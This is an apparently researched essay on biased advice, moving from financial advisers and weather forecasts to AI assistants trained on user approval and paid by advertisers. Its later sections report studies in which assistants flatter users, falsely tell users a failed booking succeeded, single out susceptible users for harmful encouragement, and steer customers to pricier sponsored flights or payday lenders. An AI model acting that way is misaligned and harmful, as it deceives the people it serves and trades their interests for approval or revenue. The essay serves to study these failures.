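The argument requires that customers who know about the overpriced extras can avoid them cheaply, and that enough other customers never think about the extras. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which people can withhold information but can't lie. In that setting, sceptical customers assume that a hidden price is high, so firms do better to reveal it. Many real customers don't seem to make this inference. Gabaix and Laibson cite a British survey in which half of respondents knew nothing about their own bank's charges for common services, and a study in which only 3% of printer owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought the machine.

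A mutual fund company could explain that picking stocks doesn't work and that fees are the main predictable influence on returns. But customers who believed it would buy index funds, which track the market and earn the company little. A bookmaker that explained how its margin compounds in a parlay would also earn less if its customers then took the sign-up bonus and placed only single bets.

Honest firms may also struggle to attract customers. In a statement to Congress, the economist Antoinette Schoar suggested that when many people know little about finance, less scrupulous advisers can lure them with exaggerated claims.

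### Do financial advisers believe their own advice?

In *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) tested what financial advisers tell their clients by sending trained auditors to meet advisers and present different portfolios. Some portfolios reflected a mistake that is profitable for advisers, such as chasing funds with high recent returns. Others, such as one made up of very cheap index funds, ran against the advisers' interests.

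The advisers in the study tended to encourage the auditors to chase returns and to push actively managed funds with higher fees, even when the auditor already had a well-diversified, low-fee portfolio. An adviser who put clients first would have discouraged chasing returns and left the cheap index funds alone.

Biased advice can come from advisers who put their own income first, but also from advisers who sincerely believe that active management works. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs to know how advisers invest their own money. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) uses this information for a large sample of Canadian advisers. It finds that advisers typically make the same mistakes as their clients: they trade too often, chase returns, diversify too little and prefer expensive funds.

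In a 2018 draft, Linnainmaa and colleagues studied 1999–2013 records from two firms, covering almost 500,000 clients and the 3,276 advisers who had personal portfolios there. The funds in advisers' own portfolios charged an average of 2.43% a year, slightly more than the 2.36% in clients' portfolios. After fees, both groups trailed comparable passive investments by about 3% a year.

Three findings suggest that the advisers did not buy expensive funds only to make their sales pitch more convincing. Clients could not see an adviser's portfolio unless he showed it to them. Advisers kept buying the same kinds of funds after they left the industry, when they had nothing to sell. The average adviser would also have earned more by copying his clients, which would be surprising if he knew better than they did.

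Levitt and Syverson (2008), cited by Linnainmaa and colleagues, found that estate agents leave their own homes on the market for longer than their clients' homes and sell them at higher prices. This suggests that the agents know their advice to clients isn't the best available, whereas the Canadian advisers made almost the same choices for themselves as for their clients.

These results weaken the case that the advisers deliberately biased their advice, but they don't show that the industry is free of deliberate bias. In an earlier version of the study, *Costly Financial Advice* (2015), Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero reported that advisers sometimes made trades that served only their own interests. The 2018 draft also warns that conflicts of interest may be decisive for some advisers, and that the results may not apply to other firms or countries. It cites other research showing that brokers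 sell products worse than available alternatives, and that companies running retirement plans favour their own funds. Advisers who commit misconduct often keep their jobs or find new ones in the industry, so a damaged reputation evidently doesn't always end a career.

A firm could also profit from sincere mistakes by hiring people who already believe in expensive funds. Linnainmaa and colleagues doubt that this happened in their sample, where advisers were more like franchisees than employees and the firms checked little beyond their licences. But clients could select for these beliefs instead. Advisers with more than 100 clients had a 98.9% chance of staying in the business each year, compared with 81.2% for those with five or fewer. Clients may be drawn to advisers who confidently promise to beat the market, though this is conjecture. If so, those advisers would outlast the sceptics, and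 their advice would be sincere and profitable but wrong.

More recent research also suggests that advisers pass on their own views and habits. In *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?* (2024), Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues asked professionals and lay people how much of their money various hypothetical investors should put into risky assets. Both groups took the investors' circumstances into account in broadly sensible ways, the professionals more so, but their own characteristics and what they owned also influenced their answers.

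Andries, Bonelli and Sraer, in *Financial Advisors and Investors' Bias*, studied a brokerage firm that in 2018 stopped showing advisers whether their clients' holdings were in profit or loss. Investors tend to sell shares that have gained value and keep those that have lost it, which is called the disposition effect. After the change, this bias fell significantly among clients who relied heavily on advice. The advisers had evidently been contributing to their clients' mistake, either because they shared it or because they knew clients enjoy taking a profit. The firm reduced the bias without having to prove that anyone had acted in bad faith.

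Whether advice is sincere or self-interested matters for policy. In 2015 the US Council of Economic Advisers concluded that eliminating conflicted advice would raise returns on retirement accounts by one percentage point a year. If many advisers would recommend the same funds without a commission, banning commissions will raise returns by less than that.

Such mistakes can survive because investment results are so noisy. Suppose luck typically moves a client's return six percentage points above or below the market each year. If her adviser costs her three percentage points a year, it will take about 16 years for the average shortfall to reach two standard errors. An adviser has the same trouble learning from his own portfolio.

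### Biased rain forecasts despite daily feedback

Viewers of The Weather Channel found out every day whether it had rained, so slow feedback can't explain the channel's biased forecasts. Rain fell on only 5.5% of the days to which its same-day forecast gave a 20% chance. Across all its forecasts, Bickel and Kim found a bias towards rain, which was significant from April to September. Probabilities below 30% and above 90% were poorly calibrated.

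A viewer who kept records would have noticed the bias quickly. Over forty days with a 20% forecast of rain, she should have seen about eight wet days but would typically have seen two. If the forecasts were well calibrated, there would be two or fewer wet days less than 1% of the time.

Few viewers keep records of the channel's forecasts. The channel learned daily whether viewers were annoyed, but their annoyance is a poor guide to whether its probabilities were right.

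In a conference paper, Bickel and colleagues report that the channel also artificially avoided forecasts of exactly 50%. They attribute its performance to its forecasting policies and tools. A 50% forecast is sometimes the most accurate one available, but viewers may see it as a refusal to commit. When 50% is the right probability, forecasting 60% instead worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.01, which no viewer would notice.

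Competition didn't remove the bias either. The Weather Channel's next-day forecasts were still biased towards rain in the later comparison by Bickel and colleagues, even though the National Weather Service published its own forecasts and other private companies sold theirs.

The case shows that a provider can publish inaccurate probabilities for years, even in a market with free alternatives and quick results, if its customers don't check them against what happened. It doesn't show that the channel chose the bias to make money. Its editing software may have been responsible, as Bickel and Kim suspected.

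### When does honest advice pay?

Poor results can discipline a provider only if someone keeps track of them. It takes about a hundred games to distinguish a shaded forecast of 0.8 from an honest one of 0.6 by their Brier scores. One NFL team needs more than five regular seasons to play that many games, but the whole league plays them in less than half a season. An organisation that records the forecasts for every game could therefore detect shading years before a fan who follows only her own team.

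A provider that biases its forecasts risks losing repeat business. Suppose a betting app makes $2 a month in profit from a sports fan without biasing its forecasts, and she will probably stay for two more years, so her future business is worth $48. If biasing one forecast brings in an extra $1.50, doing so is profitable unless it has more than about a 3% chance of driving her away. If she were going to leave next month anyway, the app would risk only $2, and the chance would have to exceed 75%. Long relationships therefore help a great deal, but they don't protect a user who has less than a 3% chance of noticing a single biased forecast.

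Paying the provider the same amount whatever the user chooses removes the simplest reason to bias the advice. An adviser who charges by the hour gains nothing from selling an expensive fund. But hourly pay would not have changed the minds of Canadian advisers who bought expensive funds for themselves, and a website that charges a flat subscription can still profit from publishing what fans want to hear.

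Sceptical users can protect credulous ones if everyone receives the same advice, because a provider that exaggerates loses the sceptics' business. This protection disappears when the provider can tell the two groups apart and treat them differently, as the illegal bookmakers Strumpf studied did.

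## Do AI assistants learn to say what users want to hear?

An AI assistant writes a new answer for every user, so sceptical users do little to protect credulous ones. It can praise a Bengals fan's bet on her team and then praise a rival fan's bet against it. Ordinary training can produce this sycophancy, because companies train assistants partly on people's approval, and people often like to hear that they are right.

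### How approval enters training

A developer first trains a language model to predict text and then to imitate good answers. The next stage is usually reinforcement learning from human feedback. Human raters compare two answers to the same question and pick the one they think is better. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give answers scores that predict these choices. The assistant then answers many questions, the reward model scores the answers, and the developer adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. Any mistake the raters share can pass through the reward model into the assistant.

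Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a mild preference for agreement can grow along the way. Suppose the fan tells the assistant that $65 is a bargain for her Bengals bet, which is worth only $60. The assistant can agree with her or correct her. If raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time, the reward model will score it higher by the logarithm of the odds:

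ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405.

Suppose the assistant would have agreed with her 30% of the time before this stage. Reinforcement learning pushes it towards higher scores, while a penalty keeps it from moving too far from the original model. If β measures how much weight the developer gives to scores relative to the penalty, training multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by e^(0.405β), or 1.5^β.

| Strength of training (β) | How often the assistant agrees |
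|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 39% |
| 3 | 59% |
| 5 | 76% |

With strong training, the assistant agrees with the user 76% of the time, although raters preferred the agreeing answer only 60% of the time. This can happen without anyone asking for agreement or profiting from her bet.

A majority of raters who like agreement isn't always enough, however. The reward model works with the logarithm of the odds, so a few corrections that raters overwhelmingly prefer can outweigh many that they mildly dislike. If the agreeing answer wins 60% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average score difference is

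0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.595 = −0.095.

Mild training would then make the assistant agree less often, but strong training could still make it agree more often if a few agreeing answers score exceptionally well.

Raters may prefer agreement because it seems more supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter, Shapira and colleagues expect more sycophancy when the person who asks the question also rates the answer. They have not tested this conjecture. The thumbs-up button in a chat window lets users rate answers to their own questions, so the Bengals fan would be rating advice about the Bengals.

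Researchers tested how often reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above a correction. They took factual questions and added a user's wrong suggestion or challenge, such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The answers endorsing the mistake scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers had a model write several answers and kept the one with the highest score, agreement with the mistake rose on those questions and fell on the others. Training on approval can therefore make an assistant more honest on some questions and more sycophantic on others.

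One remedy is to subtract points from answers that agree with a false belief. In the example, a penalty of 0.405 would return the assistant to agreeing 30% of the time. Shapira and colleagues prove that a penalty of this form changes the trained model as little as possible while preventing sycophancy from rising, though they leave testing its benefits to others. The penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement and to know that the user is wrong, which is hard when she asks about something that hasn't happened yet.

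### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure involved GPT-4o, then a model behind OpenAI's assistant ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI began releasing an update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, staff could see that it was behaving badly, and they changed its standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

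OpenAI explained the failure in two posts. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". According to the more detailed second post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used fresher data and memory, the feature that carries information about a user from one conversation to the next.

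OpenAI believes that the changes, which had each looked beneficial by themselves, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The company said that users sometimes give agreeable answers higher ratings, and that these ratings had probably amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

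The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it because of their reaction.

That trial was poorly suited to catching the problem. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model trained to earn a thumbs-up should do well on these measures whether it helps people or flatters them. The only warning came from the expert testers, and the company overruled them.

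OpenAI's account is unusually good evidence that training on user approval can bias an assistant, because the company could see both the training signals and the resulting behaviour. It is weaker evidence about the thumbs-up signal in particular, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no figures for how much each change contributed.

The trouble began before the update. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times investigation syndicated in The Star, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Restoring an earlier version in April may therefore have removed only part of the problem.

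OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good. It also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which should help more when flattery leads to regret than when users remain pleased with it.

### Training on simulated users

Before the GPT-4o update, researchers had already shown the danger of training on user ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on ratings from users simulated by other language models. The model had already had safety training and almost always behaved well at the start.

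In one setting, users asked the assistant to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about it. After training, the assistant often told them the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk them out of the trip instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. In another setting, users wanted support for harmful plans such as taking drugs, and the assistant learned to encourage those plans.

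Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users in the second setting approve of harmful encouragement. The assistant learned to recognise these users from their background information and encouraged their plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This earns the most approval because most users disapprove of harmful answers and only a few approve. The illegal bookmakers whom Strumpf studied also saved their worst prices for customers who would accept them, but they chose those customers themselves rather than leaving the choice to a trained model.

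The obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing in ordinary safety training data, even as 75% of the total, barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to notice.

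Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change after the harmful training. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the tests showed no difference from the original model. Checking the model's answers in the kinds of conversations it had trained on was a better way to detect the harmful behaviour, at least when it was more blatant, but only the developer has those conversations.

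The experiment shows what training on approval can do, but not how often it happens in commercial products. The researchers wrote the scenarios to make bad behaviour rewarding, and they acknowledge that one of the four settings was unrealistic. Their largest model had 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The 2% result is still troubling because it suggests a model can learn to give bad advice even when most people don't reward it.

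El and Zou trained models on the choices of a simulated audience. In one sales pitch, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description never mentioned the material. The results were less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. The summary reports a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two different training methods. The method with the 6.3-point gain in sales raised deception by 5.7%, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.41%.

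The social media results are more informative. Training made both models' posts more popular with the audience. The model whose disinformation rose won 57.5% of contests against its untrained version, and the model whose disinformation fell won 52.4%. So although an audience can reward a model for false claims, a model can also become more popular while making fewer of them.

### How people respond to agreeable advice

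*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in 11 widely used models and tested its effects on people. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a personal conflict. Forum readers had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes an example from the study in which someone had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top reply on Reddit said that visitors should take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

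The Reddit comparison is biased against the models because the researchers selected posts that people had condemned. Reddit users may also be more argumentative than most advisers, although Cheng and colleagues got similar results using paid workers' judgements.

The researchers next asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. After eight rounds of conversation, people who had talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more, and their stated likelihood of returning to it for similar advice was 13% higher.

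In two further experiments, 1,605 people read advice about an imagined conflict, and the effects on their judgement were larger. Making the style warmer or more neutral did not significantly change these effects, nor did telling participants that the advice came from an AI model instead of a person. Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair". Gentzkow and Shapiro's model of reputation would predict this, since people who are sure they are right will take agreement as a sign of good judgement.

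These results give a company a reason to tolerate sycophancy, but they don't show how much it would earn from it. The experiments asked people whether they intended to return but didn't track whether they did. Cheng and colleagues also compared endorsement with disapproval and left out a neutral version, because people often read neutral answers as approval. So an assistant that corrected users tactfully might lose fewer of them than the 13% figure suggests.

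In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) compared AI and human advisers under the same conditions. Participants entered a real lottery for £97 and decided in advance how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody.

The AI advisers affirmed what participants were doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. Participants noticed that the AI was more sycophantic, yet still rated it as more trustworthy and its advice as better. Their decisions, however, did not differ significantly:

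| Adviser | Average donation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | £25.80 | £21.90 to £29.70 |
| Another participant | £28.30 | £24.50 to £32.20 |
| Nobody | £30.40 | £26.20 to £34.50 |

This gives some reason to doubt that people act on whatever a trusted assistant tells them, but it doesn't show that AI advice has no effect. Compared with no advice, the figures are compatible with anything from a fall of about £10, a third of the average donation, to a rise of about £1.

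An adviser who agrees with everyone would also be unlikely to change the average. When the researchers asked ChatGPT-5.5 directly how it would divide the prize, it gave all £97 to charity in each of 20 attempts. In conversation, it suggested an average of £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Maier and colleagues conclude that the model adapted to the users' point of view.

Adapting to a user may be reasonable when she is deciding how generous to be, because there is no correct answer. It is more harmful when she is about to pay $65 for a bet worth $60. If the assistant agrees with her and she places the bet she had planned, an experiment like this one would show no change in behaviour, even though she loses $5 on average that an honest answer might have saved her.

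### Engagement and what users say they want

Companies can also train or tune a product to increase use, without asking for ratings. Social media companies have done this for longer than AI companies. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether this practice gives people what they say they want. In February 2023 they collected tweets from the feeds of 806 Twitter users. Half came from Twitter's ranking, which predicted what each user would reply to, share or linger on. The other half were the latest posts from accounts the user followed. Participants then said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see more like it.

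Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets that Twitter's ranking had chosen, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked the political tweets it chose less than the alternatives, by 0.18 standard deviations. The ranking also favoured posts that were angrier and more hostile towards the other political side. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site, so a company that judged it by time spent would have missed users' dissatisfaction with the political tweets it chose.

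In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) call engagement at best an indirect proxy for the values people say they hold. But asking people directly what they want creates another problem, because it can favour material that agrees with them. When Milli and colleagues reordered the same tweets by users' stated preferences, the feeds became less angry and less partisan, mostly because they contained fewer posts from the other side. Hostility towards the user's own side fell, but hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

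An AI company faces the same choice of what to measure. It could reward an assistant for keeping people talking if it counts messages or return visits, or for telling them they are right if it counts thumbs-ups. The company couldn't learn from either measure whether the Bengals fan got a good estimate of her team's chances.

### Is profit the cause?

The simplest commercial explanation is that companies allow sycophancy because it keeps customers, and there is some evidence that this incentive exists. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published three months after the GPT-4o failure, OpenAI said it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users accomplish what they came to do. It also said it tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, and that people who find ChatGPT helpful will subscribe. OpenAI treats returning as a sign of usefulness, but in Cheng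 and colleagues' experiments, people were also more willing to return to a model that flattered them.

Commercial pressure continued after the failure. In October 2025, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by year's end. The newspaper also reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about the spring model, but others in the company overruled it. The Decoder connects the growth target to the revenue OpenAI needs to support a valuation of about $500 billion.

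These reports show that people at OpenAI knew safety and popularity could conflict, but not that anyone decided the model should flatter users to keep them. The October goal can't have caused the GPT-4o update, which came six months earlier.

The training mechanism could explain the bias without a profit motive. A university laboratory that wanted only to build a helpful assistant could collect the same comparisons and end up with a model that has the same bias. Anyone can download and run seven of the 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested. Their developers don't automatically earn anything when someone returns to a downloaded copy, yet these models were still far more likely than people to endorse users' actions. This evidence isn't conclusive, because some of these developers also run their own assistants and may train their models in similar ways.

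Sycophancy can also embarrass a company. OpenAI had to publicly withdraw an update to GPT-4o and acknowledge that sycophantic conversations can be unsettling and cause distress. It later set 13 February 2026 as the date for retiring the model, despite protests from users who found its successor cold. According to Fortune (2026), 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used GPT-4o every day, which the magazine estimated at about 100,000 people. Losing them would matter little to a company of OpenAI's size, so the decision is weak evidence of what it would do if flattery were keeping a tenth of its customers.

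The most plausible account combines the two explanations. Approval is easy to collect and often does reflect good answers, so a developer has legitimate reasons to train on it. Commercial incentives make it harder to notice or correct the errors this training reinforces, because the flawed model also performs well in user trials. In the GPT-4o case, positive reactions from trial users persuaded OpenAI to release a model that some of its experts distrusted. This fits emergent shading better than deliberate shading, but even calling it emergent shading assumes that flattery is profitable in the long run, which nobody outside the companies has measured.

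Outsiders can question a model and count how often it agrees with people who are wrong, as Cheng and colleagues did, but they can't see how much weight a company gives to thumbs-up ratings in training. OpenAI's posts list the types of reward signal it uses but not their weights. To find out whether commercial goals make an assistant more sycophantic, a researcher would need results from trials in which users preferred a less honest version, and a record of which version the company released.

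## Do AI assistants favour whoever pays the provider?

Training on approval can push an assistant towards what its users like to hear, and payments from advertisers and shops could also push it towards what those businesses want to sell. Experiments show that many models favour a sponsor when instructed to, but there is much less evidence on whether payments affect the answers of the assistants that most people use.

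### How assistants earn money

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists four sources of revenue: consumer subscriptions, sales to businesses, usage fees from developers and advertisements in ChatGPT, which began in February 2026. By the end of August, ads were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year. In October they were available in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

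At launch, ads appeared below ChatGPT's answers for logged-in adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan, which cost $8 a month in America. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), more expensive plans have no ads, and free users can avoid them by accepting fewer messages a day. The company matches ads to the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and responses to ads. Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) describes a custom language model that uses several messages to work out what a user wants and runs the auction among advertisers.

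*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) compares other companies' official policies as of May 2026. Google shows ads above and below AI Overviews, the AI summaries in its search results, and in some countries inside them. Microsoft puts ads below the answers of its assistant, Copilot. Meta may use people's conversations with its AI to choose the ads they see on its other services. Perplexity lets Americans buy products through its assistant but says that advertisers can't pay to have theirs included. Anthropic shows no ads in its assistant, Claude.

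ChatGPT's advertisers pay for views or clicks, so OpenAI's income from an ad doesn't directly depend on how much the user ends up spending. Commissions create a stronger conflict of interest. *Querying with Conflicts of Interest* (2026) points out that shopping websites often charge sellers a percentage of the price, so they earn more when customers choose a more expensive version of the same product. Suppose a $600 flight and a $1,200 flight would suit a passenger equally well, and a booking site earns a 10% commission only on the $1,200 flight. If the site's assistant persuades her to buy that one, the site gains $120 and she spends $600 more than she needed to. OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity have all built ways to buy things through their assistants, which could make commissions more important.

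### What the companies promise

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) states the company's main rule: "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." OpenAI also promises to label ads, keep them separate from answers and hide conversations from advertisers. It said it would not show ads near sensitive subjects such as health or politics.

Another of OpenAI's principles is not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. The principle doesn't cover the number of visits, which the company also tracks, and each visit is another chance to show an ad.

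Advertising could influence answers directly if the model saw the ads while writing. A company can prevent this by keeping the ad system separate from the model. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the model first writes an answer without ads. A separate system then inserts labelled text that advertisers submitted in advance, without changing the model's sentences.

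Even when ads are kept separate from the model, ad revenue can still influence its answers indirectly through training. If a company tried two versions of an assistant and released the one that earned more from ads, the assistant's answers could drift towards whatever leads people to buy, even if the model had never seen an ad. OpenAI's promise to optimise answers for helpfulness would rule this out, but outsiders can't check whether it keeps that promise because they don't see how it chooses between versions.

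OpenAI reported in March 2026 that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few users dismissed the ads. This suggests that the ads don't annoy people much, but trust is a poor test of whether answers are independent. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people often described sycophantic models as objective, and Qiu and Mei cite research in which users often failed to notice ads embedded in a chatbot's answers.

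In *Claude is a space to think*, Anthropic rejects even labelled ads in its assistant. It gives the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would explore the possible causes, while one with ads would also have a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic argues that even ads kept apart from the answers would give it a reason to keep people in the chat, and that advertising tends to spread once a company depends on the revenue. It says it may change this policy, and promises to explain its reasons if it does.

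The policy leaves Claude with no advertiser to favour, but the company overstates its effect when it says that "Claude's only incentive is to give a helpful answer." The company earns money from subscriptions and business contracts, so it also gains when customers overrate the product.

### Models with a sponsor

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as the assistant on a flight-booking website. The model's standing instructions named the site's sponsors and encouraged it to favour their flights, without requiring it to. A customer then asked for a recommendation, and the model had to choose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer. They picked the sponsors at random, so a model's bias towards a particular airline couldn't explain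 the results.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. In a second test, the customer asked to book a flight with an airline that wasn't a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative, and GPT-5.1 did so in 88% of trials. The researchers then counted how often the model failed to mention the sponsorship. In a third test, a customer in financial trouble asked for advice, and the sponsors were payday lenders, which offer very expensive short-term loans.

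| Model | Recommended the dearer sponsored flight | Left out the sponsorship when raising an alternative | Suggested a payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% | over 60% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 69% | over 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% | over 60% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% | 0–1% |

Of the five models, Claude 4.5 Opus did the most to protect customers from bad purchases but was the least likely to tell them about a sponsor, so a single score for "resisting advertisers" would hide the difference between these two behaviours.

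In Wu and colleagues' tests, the AI models steered customers through emphasis and omission, as newspapers do in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model. The researchers detected no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers. In about 95% of trials, Grok 4.1 Fast described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the customer had asked for. Since the sponsors were chosen at random, the sponsored flight could have been the better one in at most half of the trials, even ignoring its higher price.

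The models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to customers who seemed richer. On average, they recommended it to 64% of customers with well-paid occupations and 49% of those with poorly paid ones. Rich passengers also get nothing for the extra $600, though the money matters less to them. When a customer could afford only the cheaper ticket, the models still recommended the sponsored one in 21% of trials.

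One defence of the models is that a business that pays for a model can expect it to follow instructions, and that a human sales assistant would also mention the company's partners. This defence applies to much of the flight test but not to the payday loans, because there the model was instructed to promote the lenders only when this was necessary for the user's benefit.

Obedience also doesn't explain why GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time when the researchers told them to consider only the customer's interests. The same instruction made most models recommend it less often, as expected.

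These results show what models do when a company instructs them to favour a sponsor, but they aren't evidence that ChatGPT or any other consumer assistant has such instructions. OpenAI says that ads don't affect ChatGPT's answers. Travel agents and shops that build their own assistants on these models may be the more immediate risk, because any of them can add a similar sentence to the instructions, which customers normally can't see.

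### A short request that removes most of the steering

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the tests on ten models that anyone can download and on two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Without any countermeasure, the share of trials in which a model recommended the sponsored flight ranged from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. The researchers then added one of four short requests to the customer's message:

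| Request added by the customer | Ten downloadable models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The most effective request combined a table with an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. The instruction worked almost as well without a table, and the researchers didn't test a table without the instruction. Although the paper's title credits the table, the customer's protection may have come mainly from telling the model exactly how to choose.

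This defence is harder to use when price isn't what matters. Someone who asks whether her team will win, or which fund to buy, can't tell the assistant to pick the cheapest acceptable answer. And a table helps only if the assistant has all the options. If a booking site removes its sponsors' rivals from the list of flights, the table will be neutral but incomplete.

The two OpenAI models still promoted a payday lender in all 200 trials, and the ten others did so in 958 of 1,000. The researchers counted as promotion any reply that contained certain lenders' names or phrases such as "payday loan", so some of these replies may have been warnings. They checked 30 replies by hand and put the overcount below 2%, although a sample of 30 can't rule out a figure of nearly 10%. Even at that rate, the ten other models would have promoted a lender in more than 85% of trials. Maier and colleagues doubt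 that better-informed users or price-comparison sites would solve this, because a person in financial distress can't shop around.

The follow-up also shows that the exact rates are uncertain. Both teams used an AI model to classify the replies about flights. When three models classified the same 1,000 replies, the share recommending the sponsored flight was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on the model. Their classifications differed even more on whether a reply had disclosed the sponsorship, so the middle column of the first table is less reliable than the column before it. Under all three models, the request for a table nearly eliminated the steering.

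Neither team found a strong tendency in models to raise the company's revenue. When Maier and colleagues increased the site's commission from 1% to 20%, GPT-3.5's recommendations changed by at most seven percentage points. Increasing the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed them by about 80 points. The models seem to follow the request to favour a sponsor without calculating how much the company would earn from it.

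### An adviser with a known bias

The flight tests can't easily separate dishonesty from obedience to the company. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, instead gave the AI model its own stake in a client's decision. They used Crawford and Sobel's cheap-talk model, in which a sceptical client can learn from a biased adviser only the range in which the true value lies.

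The AI adviser is given a number between 0 and 1 and sends the client one message. The client tries to match the number, but the adviser scores best if she overshoots it by the amount of the adviser's bias, which the researchers varied from 0 to 0.12. They tested eight models and collected almost 40,000 messages.

If the true number is 0.50 and the bias is 0.12, an honest adviser says 0.50. A strategic adviser facing a sceptical client says only that the number is above 0.26, because at this bias the theory allows just two credible messages, one for each side of that point. The models typically gave 0.62, the true number plus the whole bias. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of their figures were within 0.002 of the true number plus the bias. With no bias, they gave the true number. Telling them to maximise their score or to be honest barely changed how much information they passed on.

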